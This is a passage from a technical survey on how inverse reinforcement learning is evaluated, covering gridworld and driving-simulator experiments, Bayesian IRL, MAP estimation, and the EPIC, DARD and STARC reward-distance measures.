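| Go back and forth between hall and kitchen | 0, 5.3, 4.7 | 0, −0.71, 0.71 | 1 | Go to the bedroom |

In the first row, the expert's feature expectations differ from the bedroom policy's by −9, 0 and 9. The weights that give the expert the largest lead are this difference scaled to length 1. The optimal policy for the resulting reward is to head for the kitchen, which matches the expert exactly, so the loop stops. The second row works the same way, with a difference of 0, −4.3 and 4.3.

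Both runs end with a policy that collects 9 out of a possible 9 under the true reward, but they learn different rewards. One penalizes the bedroom and the other penalizes the hall, while the cat's true reward penalizes neither. If somebody shuts the kitchen door, the two learned rewards lead the cat to different rooms. The demonstrations were identical, and the difference came entirely from the random first policy.

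The large grid leaves similar room for error. Suppose a region with a weight of 0.02 lies next to one with a weight of 0.3. The expert has almost no reason to stop in the poorer region, so a learner that guesses zero or a slightly negative weight for it loses almost nothing. The mistake would barely change the ratio, but it would matter a great deal if someone walled off the richer region.

As in Ng and Russell's continuous grid, the learner could choose differently from the expert in many squares and still score close to 1. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticised the method for leaving the reward ambiguous and for not resolving which of the many policies with the same feature totals to choose. It still kept feature matching in its method, because matching guarantees the expert's level of reward even when the data can't identify the reward itself.

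*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it reasonable to treat the recovered weights as an estimate of the true ones if the matching policy is optimal under them. It adds that many other weights would generally produce a match as well. If the final policy is a mixture, its parts came from different guesses about the reward, so there may be no single recovered reward to compare with the true one.

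Abbeel and Ng reply that they never aimed to recover the reward. Their guarantees, they write, depend on matching feature expectations, "not on recovering the true underlying reward function". This fully answers the objection for someone who wants an apprentice to work in the same grid.

Scoring the policy under a hidden reward fits less well with Abbeel and Ng's reason for learning a reward. They argue that reinforcement learning rests on the idea that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The gridworld gives good evidence that the reward is succinct, since learning 64 weights took far fewer demonstrations than learning a table of actions, but it gives no evidence that the reward is transferable, because they scored every policy in the grid where the expert had acted.

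*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the distinction precise for a related model, in which the expert's choice probabilities show how strongly it prefers each action. In that model, any reward that fits the behaviour gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. If either changes, evaluating policies requires recovering the exact reward.

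## Two driving simulators without a true reward, 2004 and 2007

Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example of a task whose reward nobody can write down, and also as their second experiment. They acknowledged that, unlike in the gridworld, they had no true reward to score the learner against. Instead, they tested whether a program that learned from a recording of a person's driving then drove in the same style.

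### Five styles on one highway

The simulated car travels along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), faster than every other car. Three of its five actions steer it smoothly into one of the lanes, and the other two make it drive off the road, along the left or right side. Because the car can't brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

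The learner has 15 features. Five record which lane the car is in, counting the ground on each side of the road as a lane. The other ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths from −7 to +2. A distance of zero means a collision.

The demonstrator drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the simulator took ten samples a second, or 1,200 per style:

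- Nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off-road.
- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars.
- Right lane nasty: drive off-road on the right, but come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, which means crashing into the ones in the way.

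The dangerous styles make this a better test because a program that drove sensibly regardless of what it was shown would pass on the first style but fail on the second.

Abbeel and Ng ran their algorithm for 30 rounds on each style and chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. They reported that the algorithm qualitatively reproduced all five styles, and put videos of the demonstrations and the learned drivers online.

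Choosing by inspection might make the result look better than an automatic choice would. The experimenters knew which style they wanted and could pick the best match from about 30 candidates. This shows that the candidates included a good imitation, but not that the algorithm could have chosen it unaided. A stricter test would have asked people who didn't know the intended styles to match the learned drivers to the demonstrations.

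### How closely the learner matched

Besides the videos, Abbeel and Ng published feature expectations for six of the 15 features, along with the reward weights that produced each chosen policy. These are the figures for three of the styles:

| Style | Quantity | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
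| | Learner | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | Expert | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | Learner | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Middle lane | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
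| | Learner | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Every expert figure is a whole number of samples divided by 1,200, so the entries can be read as shares of the two minutes. Like the demonstrator, the "nice" learner almost never hit anything and spent 60 per cent of its time in the right lane. They differed most in the left lane, where the learner spent 9 per cent of its time and the demonstrator 13.

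The nasty learner is harder to judge. It spent 13.3 per cent of its time in collisions, against the demonstrator's 11.7, so it did better by the stated aim. But it spent only 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane, against the demonstrator's 47. That difference is irrelevant if only hitting cars mattered, but the learner would have lost nearly a third of the value if the demonstrator had cared only about being in the middle lane. The matching bound from the gridworld covers both cases, but it is useful only when the totals are close, which they aren't here.

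The demonstrator's figures are also uncertain because they come from a single two-minute drive. Another drive in the same style would have met different traffic and produced different shares, so without a second recording we can't tell whether 32 per cent is unusually low. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) used a better comparison for human driving in a later simulator. It compared the learner's average speed, and the time the learner spent within two car lengths of other cars, with the same statistics from demonstrations held back from training.

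The two right-lane styles give the clearest evidence that the learner responded to the demonstrations. In the nice version, the demonstrator spent 71 per cent of the time in the right lane and 29 per cent off-road on the right. In the nasty version, the demonstrator reversed those shares. The learner spent 74 per cent of the time in the right lane and 26 per cent off-road in the nice version, and 27 and 73 per cent in the nasty one. It had no collisions in the nice version but was colliding 5.7 per cent of the time in the nasty one, compared with 6 per cent for the demonstrator.

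### Reading the reward weights

Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, but say the values "generally make intuitive sense". In the nice style, for instance, collisions and driving off-road have negative weights, and the right lane has a larger positive weight than the other two lanes.

Some of this pattern comes from the method. As in the gridworld, each feature's weight is proportional to the amount the expert collected minus the amount a mixture of earlier policies collected. The car is always in exactly one of the five lanes, so the expert's lane shares add up to 1, and so do the mixture's. The five differences, and therefore the five lane weights, must add up to zero. The published weights do so in every driving style, apart from rounding.

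The algorithm therefore can't give all five lanes a positive weight, even if the driver enjoys them all. A negative weight doesn't mean that the driver dislikes a lane. Only the differences between the lane weights matter, because adding the same number to all five adds the same constant to the reward in every state.

The six reported weights are also only part of the reward. In the "right lane nasty" style, the right lane has a weight of 0.0590, the off-road strip beside it 0.0564 and collisions 0.1079. A car driven by those weights alone would stay on the road, yet the learned driver spent 73 per cent of its time off it. The nine distance features, whose weights the paper omits, presumably explain the difference.

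The middle-lane driver's collision weight is more puzzling. This driver was supposed to ignore other cars, so the natural weight is zero, but the algorithm returned 0.0094, which taken literally means a slight preference for collisions. The weight is positive because the algorithm compares the demonstrator with a mixture of earlier policies. The demonstrator spent 6 per cent of the time in collisions simply by staying in the middle lane, and the mixture must have spent slightly less.

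On this highway the error is harmless, because the middle lane's weight is 86 times as large and the reward for a collision in another lane could not outweigh it. The error could matter on a road with two equally good middle lanes, one empty and one with a slow car. Other things being equal, a planner using the learned reward would choose the lane with the car, while the demonstrator would have no preference.

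The lane weights for the same driver are more misleading. They are −0.2765 for the left lane and −0.5099 for the right, but only −0.0108 and −0.0154 for the two off-road strips. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a car following these weights would drive on the grass rather than in either open lane. The demonstration doesn't support that preference, because the driver never left the middle lane and so gave no evidence of how the other four compare. Their order reflects how often the earlier policies used them. A reward that reproduces the demonstrated behaviour perfectly can therefore still rank the other options arbitrarily, which matters once the preferred one is unavailable.

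### A game against the reward

A learner that matches its demonstrator will also copy bad driving. That was the point of the nasty style, but it is a drawback for somebody who wants a good driver and has only a poor one to learn from. Syed and Schapire replaced matching with a game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies, ψ, and an imaginary adversary chooses the reward weights, w, to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the expert. The value of the game is

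v\* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E],

where μ(ψ) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the learner and the expert. The adversary's weights must add up to 1, and none can be negative.

Once the learner has chosen, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest or its deficit is largest. The value v\* is therefore the largest lead that the learner can guarantee on its worst feature. If v\* is positive, the learner collects more of every feature than the expert, so it does better under any permitted reward.

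The game's value, v\*, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary chooses first. The learner then knows the reward and can compute an optimal policy for it, which is at least as good as the expert's. The guarantee for the learned policy is only a lower bound. With enough demonstrations and rounds of computation, the policy's value is, with high probability, at least V(π_E) + v\* − ε, where V(π_E) is the expert's value and ε is a chosen margin of error.

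The extra information comes from the rule against negative weights. Researchers must define each feature so that more of it is better, such as "not touching another car". If they don't know whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. A learner that exceeds the expert on one then falls short on the other, and Syed's *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010) proves that the optimal learner must match the expert on that feature exactly.

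Knowing the signs doesn't help the learner improve on the expert in every feature unless all the features can rise together. They can't in the cat's flat, with one feature per room, because every policy collects a total of 10 across the three rooms, and more time in the kitchen means less time somewhere else. No policy can beat the expert on all three features, so v\* is zero and the learner has to match the expert. The lane features of the 2004 simulator would have the same effect.

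Syed and Schapire find an approximate solution by playing the game repeatedly. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for the resulting reward. It then lowers the weights, most of all on the features where that policy did best relative to the expert, so that the next policy concentrates on those where it did worse. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds. With k features, the number of rounds needed grows with log k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k.

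### Learning from a bad driver

To compare the two approaches, Syed and Schapire built a driving game like the 2004 simulator, with random traffic on a three-lane highway. This time the car had three speeds, and the game used only three features. The collision feature was 0 while the car was touching another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and the speed feature was ½, ¾ or 1.

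One expert drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. The other drove as slowly as possible and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Syed and Schapire trained their own algorithm and Abbeel and Ng's projection method on each expert, and also ran their algorithm without an expert.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
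| Projection method, taught by the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, taught by the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, taught by the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, taught by the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method matched both experts on every measure in the table. The game method's driver beat the bad expert on all three features, so it was better under every reward the researchers allowed. This comparison is sounder than a judgement of driving style because it requires knowing only the sign of each reward weight, not the true reward.

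The fast expert is a harder case for the theory. The learner kept to top speed and more than halved the collisions, but it didn't slow down to avoid the rest. Syed explains that the true reward might depend on speed alone, in which case any slower policy would do worse than the expert. Because no policy can beat top speed, v\* must be zero here. An exact copy of the expert would also achieve zero, so the formula doesn't explain why the collisions fell. Syed later proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of algorithm also improves the second-worst feature once it has secured the worst, then the third-worst, and so on, which would account for the drop in collisions.

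The last two rows have the same figures. The learner drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and hit nothing, whether it had watched a terrible driver or nobody. Its good driving came from the three features and their signs, which the researchers supplied, so it is not evidence that the algorithm inferred anything from the expert's behaviour.

The learner was also no better by the bad expert's own standards. If the expert really wants to hit cars, the true weight on avoiding them is negative, which the rules of the game forbid, and under that reward the learner failed completely. A learner that watched the nasty driver and then avoided every car would have counted as a failure in 2004, but the same response to a similar driver counted as a success in 2007. Because there was no true reward, the right behaviour depended on the researchers' purpose.

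The later test with randomly drawn reward weights, in which the learners outscored a fast expert, used this same simulator. Syed reports similar gains for the game method with two slow experts. One avoided cars by driving off-road and averaged 6.32, against the learner's 8.76. The other stayed on the road but hit cars and averaged 7.49, against the learner's 9.74. When the reward depended only on the feature each expert was best at, expert and learner tied. These averages measure how well the learner would serve a random person who likes speed and dislikes crashes, not how well it inferred what the expert wanted.

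### A robotic car in a parking lot

Researchers judged a real car in much the same way. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used a few human demonstrations to set the trade-offs in a robotic car's path planner. The planner minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Van Laarhoven (2009), in a summary with the same title, lists the cost's seven terms: distance driven forwards, distance driven backwards, changes of direction, distance driven off-road, distance from the marked lanes, alignment with the lanes, and curvature.

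People drove a sensor-equipped car in three styles. "Nice" drivers kept to the lanes as much as possible, "sloppy" drivers could leave them, and "backward" drivers could reverse. With five examples of each style, the algorithm found weights that produced paths very similar to the human ones.

The algorithm compares the paths' totals for the seven terms, as Abbeel and Ng had done with feature expectations. A point-by-point comparison would be unfair because there may be two equally good ways round an obstacle. Van Laarhoven notes that one learned path differs slightly from the driver's but should have about the same cost. This is a weak test if the learned weights define the cost, because the planner looks for the lowest-cost path under those weights. A successful search therefore can't return a path with a higher cost than the driver's, even if the weights are wrong. Van Laarhoven also saw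 no good way to quantify the results, since a path can look like the expert's without anyone knowing how good it is.

### Identical driving from different rewards

Syed describes trying to write a reward for the driving game by hand, which shows how little the driving reveals about the reward behind it. The first version gave 10 points per step for driving fast, 5 for medium speed, 0 for driving slowly and −100 for a collision. The car drove fast and had no collisions, but spent all its time off-road. With a penalty of 50 for leaving the road, the car stayed on it and still drove fast, but had 0.5 collisions per second. After two more adjustments, the car drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road.

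The second version has the same figures as the game method's driver taught by the fast expert. An observer of either car would see fast driving, no trips onto the grass and a collision every two seconds. The driver may dislike collisions but accept this many in order to go fast, or it may put speed above everything and avoid collisions only when it can do so without slowing down. In heavier traffic, only the first kind of driver would slow down once the collisions outweighed the benefit of speed.

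A longer recording of the same traffic wouldn't settle the question because the data would look the same under both rewards, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out. The ambiguity is narrower for experts whose choices are partly random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for such experts, only potential-based shaping and reward changes in situations the expert never meets are undetectable.

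The learned drivers did cope with some new situations. Traffic in the 2004 simulator differed on every run, so the learner couldn't have succeeded by replaying the demonstrator's steering. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Levine, Popović and Koltun tested drivers trained with several methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, on a stretch of highway not used in training.

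Changing the car itself would be a harder test. The 2004 car always travelled at the same speed, so none of the 15 features measures speed and no demonstration could show whether the driver wanted to get anywhere. If somebody added a brake and planned again with the learned "nice" reward, that reward would not favour moving. A car parked in the right lane would receive the same reward as one driving there at the same distance from other cars.

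## Ramachandran and Amir, 2007: measuring the distance between rewards

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir returned to simulations with a known true reward. They measured how far the recovered reward was from the true one, and how much value the learned policy lost under the true reward. Their method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, returns a probability distribution over rewards, so it doesn't have to pick one of the many that fit the observed behavior.

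### A distribution over rewards

The method starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possible reward before the observer has seen any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. A uniform prior makes every value between −R_max and R_max equally likely in each state. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits tasks in which most states have rewards near zero. A Beta prior puts most of the probability near the two ends of the range, which suits planning tasks with a few valuable goal states.

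Next comes the likelihood, the probability of the expert's actions under a given reward. The expert is trying to maximise its total reward and follows a fixed policy, but it can make mistakes. It takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ\*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s, b, R)),

where Q\*(s, a, R) is the value of taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions b. The number α expresses the observer's confidence in the expert. At zero the expert acts at random, and as α grows it takes the best action almost every time. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Multiplying that by the prior, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which is the distribution the method returns.

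(The denominator depends on the reward, although Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant when they analyse their algorithm. Without it, a uniform prior would make the highest permitted reward in every state the most probable answer, whatever the expert did.)

In the cat's flat, suppose α is 1 and the observer sees the cat go from the hall to the kitchen. This move has a probability of 0.85 if the rewards for the bedroom, hall and kitchen are 0, 0 and 1. The probability is 0.82 if either the bedroom or the hall is also worth 0.2, and only 0.15 if the food is in the bedroom. The observation therefore counts heavily against the last reward function but hardly distinguishes the other three. Someone who plans to shut the kitchen door can see from the posterior that the cat's second choice is still unknown, which a single recovered reward would hide. Ramachandran and Amir's own example is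 a four-state problem in which a high reward in any one of three states would explain the same policy.

The reward 0, 0, 1 has a slight advantage because, in this model, mistakes are rarer when the best action is far better than the others. A cat that never errs is therefore evidence for rewards with large gaps, which Ng and Russell's gap heuristic also favored. Doubling every reward also raises the probability of the cat's move, from 0.85 to 0.97, so the size of the rewards matters in this model. But doubling α has exactly the same effect, so an observer who misjudges the expert's reliability will also misjudge the size of its rewards.

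No simple formula gives the average of this posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it from samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves at random between neighbouring points on a grid of possible rewards, accepting or rejecting each step so that it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. It recomputes the optimal policy only when a step changes which policy is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, provided that R_max shrinks as the number of states grows. They say this is no real restriction because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards, but with α fixed, smaller rewards make the modelled expert less reliable, so each observation carries less information.

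### Two losses and the best answer to each

With R for the true reward and R̂ for the recovered one, the reward loss is

‖R − R̂‖₂ = √(Σₛ (R(s) − R̂(s))²).

If a method has to return one reward, the posterior mean, m, minimises the expected square of this distance. For any other guess r,

E‖R − r‖² = E‖R − m‖² + ‖m − r‖².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the guess, and the second is zero only when r = m. For the sum of absolute errors, the best guess is the posterior median in each state.

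Policy loss compares values under the true reward:

‖V\*(R) − V^π(R)‖ₚ.

V\*(R) lists the optimal value from each state, and V^π(R) lists the value of the learned policy π. The number p sets how the losses in different states combine. With p = 1 they add up, with p = 2 the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, and with p = ∞ only the largest counts.

Arora and Doshi recommend a similar measure called inverse learning error. It uses the values of the expert's actual policy instead of the optimal policy's, so the two measures agree when the expert is optimal. If the expert is imperfect, a learner that outperforms it has a positive inverse learning error, even if the learner's policy loss is zero.

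#### Checking the theorem

Ramachandran and Amir also state that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected policy loss for every p. Their proof starts from the fact that a fixed policy's value from each state is a weighted sum of the rewards. The policy's expected value over the posterior is therefore its value under the mean reward, so the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every state.

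For p = 1 the conclusion follows because the expected loss is the sum over states of the expected optimal value minus the policy's expected value, and the chosen policy minimises every term. The proof then extends this to all p without further argument, but the step fails because the other norms don't simply add up the losses.

The flat provides a counterexample. Suppose the cat's food is equally likely to be in the bedroom or the kitchen, so the rewards are either 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1. The mean reward is 0.5, 0, 0.5. With this mean reward, a cat in either end room should stay there, because staying is worth 5 and crossing the flat is worth 4.55. Both directions are equally good for a cat in the hall, and in this example it goes to the kitchen. The table compares this policy with always heading for the kitchen.

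| Policy | Expected loss, p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the mean reward | 12.60 | 10.10 | 8.55 |
| Always head for the kitchen | 13.05 | 7.54 | 4.50 |

The first policy has the smaller sum, consistent with the theorem, but the second does better on the other two measures. The second policy loses nothing when the food is in the kitchen, but loses value from every room when the food is in the bedroom. When p is greater than 1, several losses in the same case combine to less than their sum, so a policy can do better by concentrating its losses in one case. The theorem therefore holds for the sum over states, but not in general. Ramachandran and Amir used the sum in their experiments, so the gap in the proof doesn't affect their results.

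### The random decision problems

For the main experiment, Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew each state's reward independently from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect experts. One learned by trial and error, but they kept it just short of the optimal policy. The other chose actions to maximise expected reward over a limited number of future steps. They then ran their own method, with a uniform prior, and Ng and Russell's method on the experts' trajectories.

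The Bayesian method did substantially better on both reward loss and policy loss. In their abstract, Ramachandran and Amir call this a "strong improvement" over earlier heuristic methods. They don't report the discount factor, the value of α or the number of trajectories, so it is hard to tell how much information the learners had.

The reward-loss result is also difficult to interpret because the measure grows with the number of states. If every state's reward is wrong by 1, the reward loss is 3.2 with 10 states and 32 with 1,000, though the error in each state is the same. The policy loss also grows, because it adds up the losses from all states.

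The choice of true rewards matters more. Ng and Russell's linear programme tends to set rewards to zero or to the largest permitted value, as it did in the flat. The posterior mean averages over many possible rewards, so where the behaviour reveals little, it stays near zero, the middle of the uniform prior. Zero is also the safe guess when the true rewards are drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero.

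A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose the true rewards are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A method that always answers zero has an average squared error of 1 per state. If another method always answers 1 or −1, and makes sign errors equally often for large and small rewards, it must get the sign right in more than 81 per cent of states to do better. It could learn a good deal about the expert and still have a higher reward loss than a method that learned nothing. Ng and Russell's penalty would have been much better suited to sparse true rewards, like those in their grids.

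The lower policy loss is stronger evidence for the Bayesian method, because guessing zero does not produce a good policy. It shows that allowing for mistakes helps when the experts make them. Ng and Russell's method assumes that every observed action is optimal.

Reward loss can also be high when the recovered reward is only a harmless rescaling of the true one. A low reward loss is more informative, because if it is at most ε, every state's reward is within ε of the truth. Planning with the recovered reward then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value from any state, in any environment with the same states. Policy loss provides no such guarantee for a new environment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise classifies measures that only require the best action to match as weak, and distances between whole rewards as strong.

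But the guarantee is only useful when ε is small compared with the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, ε is multiplied by 200. Ramachandran and Amir didn't test a new environment, and they say it is an open question how well a recovered reward would work if the learner's transition probabilities differed from the expert's.

#### Comparing the posterior with the rewards that fit

Ramachandran and Amir also tested reward ambiguity directly in a smaller experiment. For a problem with 16 states, they collected the randomly generated rewards that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory. They plotted the rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states, once for this collection and once for samples from the posterior, and judged the two plots very close.

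This test suits the problem better than reward loss. When many rewards fit the behaviour, a method should return all of them, and one that returns a single reward can match the true reward by luck. But the comparison was visual and covered only two of the 16 states. Two distributions can look alike for one pair of states and still differ in how the other states' rewards vary together. A numerical version could check whether regions with 90 per cent posterior probability contain the true reward in about 90 per cent of trials.

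#### Adventure games

The last experiment tested the value of prior knowledge. In a set of simulated adventure games, an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in only one fact often have similar rewards. For instance, whether the door is locked no longer matters once the agent has picked up the treasure.

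Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with an Ising prior, which they borrowed from the physics of magnets:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, J controls how strongly their rewards are linked, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. With these signs, a negative J makes neighbouring states more likely to have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir generated the dungeons by filling them with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge.

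The Ising prior gave significantly lower reward loss than the uniform and Gaussian priors. Because the method and the behaviour stayed the same, the difference in loss reflects how well each prior suited the games. Ramachandran and Amir report only reward loss here, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more accurate rewards also produced better play.

### Choi and Kim's objection to the mean

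In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued that the posterior mean is the wrong reward to return. The mean includes infinitely many rewards that don't fit the behaviour, and these can shift it so far that its optimal policy differs from the expert's. They recommended the single most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Ramachandran and Amir had considered that option but preferred the mean, because when a posterior has several peaks, the highest one represents it poorly.

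The mean reward can violate Ng and Russell's inequality only because the likelihood, which allows for mistakes, gives some probability to rewards that violate it. Averaging alone would not cause this, because the average of any rewards that satisfy the inequality also satisfies it.

Choi and Kim illustrate the objection with five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner knows the three middle rewards and must infer the other two, which lie between 0 and 1. The mean reward makes the wrong action optimal in the leftmost state, while the MAP reward leads to the expert's policy.

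The first version of this example favours MAP. Choi and Kim centred Gaussian priors with a variance of 1 on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, and say that this makes the prior mean equal to the true reward. But truncating these priors at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54 and leaves their peaks at the true values, so only the MAP estimate starts from the right answer. The objection still holds in their second version, which uses a uniform prior. There, the mean leads to the wrong action in two states, while MAP still finds the expert's policy.

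This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem for p = 1. If the model is right and the expert may have made mistakes, departing from the expert's behaviour can be the best choice on average. In the five-state example the expert was optimal, so the allowance for mistakes was misplaced.

#### When the two losses disagree

Choi and Kim also compared several methods on gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's, with ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal expert. They reported both the distance between the true and recovered weights and the value lost under the true reward. These are some of the results for a 24 by 24 grid with 36 weights:

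| Method | Distance between weights | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| MAP, Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Policy matching | 3.77 | 0.15 |
| MAP, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |

Ratliff and colleagues developed maximum margin planning, and Neu and Szepesvári developed policy matching, which adjusts the reward until the policy resembles the expert's. The first three methods have almost the same reward loss, but one loses 67 times as much value as another. The last two recovered weights several times further from the true ones but lost the least value, so ranking the methods by reward loss would put the best two last.

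Choi and Kim note that the methods with a low reward loss were those that used the true Gaussian prior. Some of those scores may reflect only the prior. The paper gives the variance of the true weights as 0.1, which would put a guess of zero for all 576 weights in a larger problem about 7.6 from the truth. If 0.1 was in fact the standard deviation, the same guess would be 2.4 away, and the methods with the Gaussian prior that Choi and Kim could run on that problem scored between 2.30 and 2.40. With 1,024 weights and a standard deviation of 0.1, the zero guess would be 3.2 away, and the methods scored between 3.11 and 3.17. This pattern suggests that the methods may have done little better than guessing zero, though only the original code or data could settle it. Including the zero guess in the comparison would have removed the doubt.

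Their racing experiment shows the opposite problem, where a small difference in rewards accompanies a large difference in behaviour. A simulated expert valued reaching the goal at 1 and driving fast at 0.1. The posterior mean gave these weights as 0.96 and 0.32, and the MAP estimate gave 1.00 and 0.29. Across all five weights, the average recovered reward was about 0.33 from the true reward for the mean and 0.30 for MAP. But the expert took 20 steps on average to reach the goal, while the driver trained on the MAP reward took 25 and the one trained on the mean took 33, because it spent longer on the track collecting the reward for speed.

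### Distances that ignore equivalent rewards

Arora and Doshi conclude from such problems that researchers should compare values rather than rewards. Later work still compared rewards directly, but first removed the differences that don't matter. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It treats two rewards as the same if they differ only by positive scaling and potential-based shaping, which includes adding a constant.

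The first step replaces each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term and subtracts the same amount from the average terms, so the standard version stays the same. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The shaped version of the cat's reward is therefore at an EPIC distance of 0 from the original.

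Gleave and colleagues proved that a small enough EPIC distance guarantees a small policy loss, even under different transition probabilities, as long as the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies use. They tested several learned rewards in a maze, and again after moving a wall. Two rewards learned from human-style labels and comparisons had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward. In the original maze, policies trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains a reward and a policy together, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and new policies trained on them did badly in both mazes. But the policies learned alongside these rewards did well in the original maze, so scoring those policies would have made the rewards look successful.

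EPIC's weakness is that the distance it gives depends on which transitions are chosen. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a false goal that is worth more than the real one. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's journeys, which never go near the false goal, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random journeys. A policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the adversarial rewards.

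Coverage can also be too broad. EPIC's averages combine states freely, so in the flat they would include a jump from the bedroom straight to the kitchen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate for transitions so unlike its training data. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses the transition probabilities to stay closer to possible moves.

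#### STARC and the link with policy loss

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defined a family of distances that also use the transition probabilities. A STARC distance removes shaping and any change that leaves each action's expected reward the same. It then divides each reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that it gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst possible loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, relative to the range of values available. EPIC gives no such lower limit.

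They also tested how well different distances track the loss from using one reward's optimal policy under the other, averaged in both directions. They generated 49,152 pairs of rewards for random decision problems with 32 states and four actions. The correlations were:

| Distance | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean distance, as in reward loss | 0.304 |
| Euclidean distance after scaling both rewards to the same size | 0.618 |
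| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with the same measure of length as EPIC | 0.856 |

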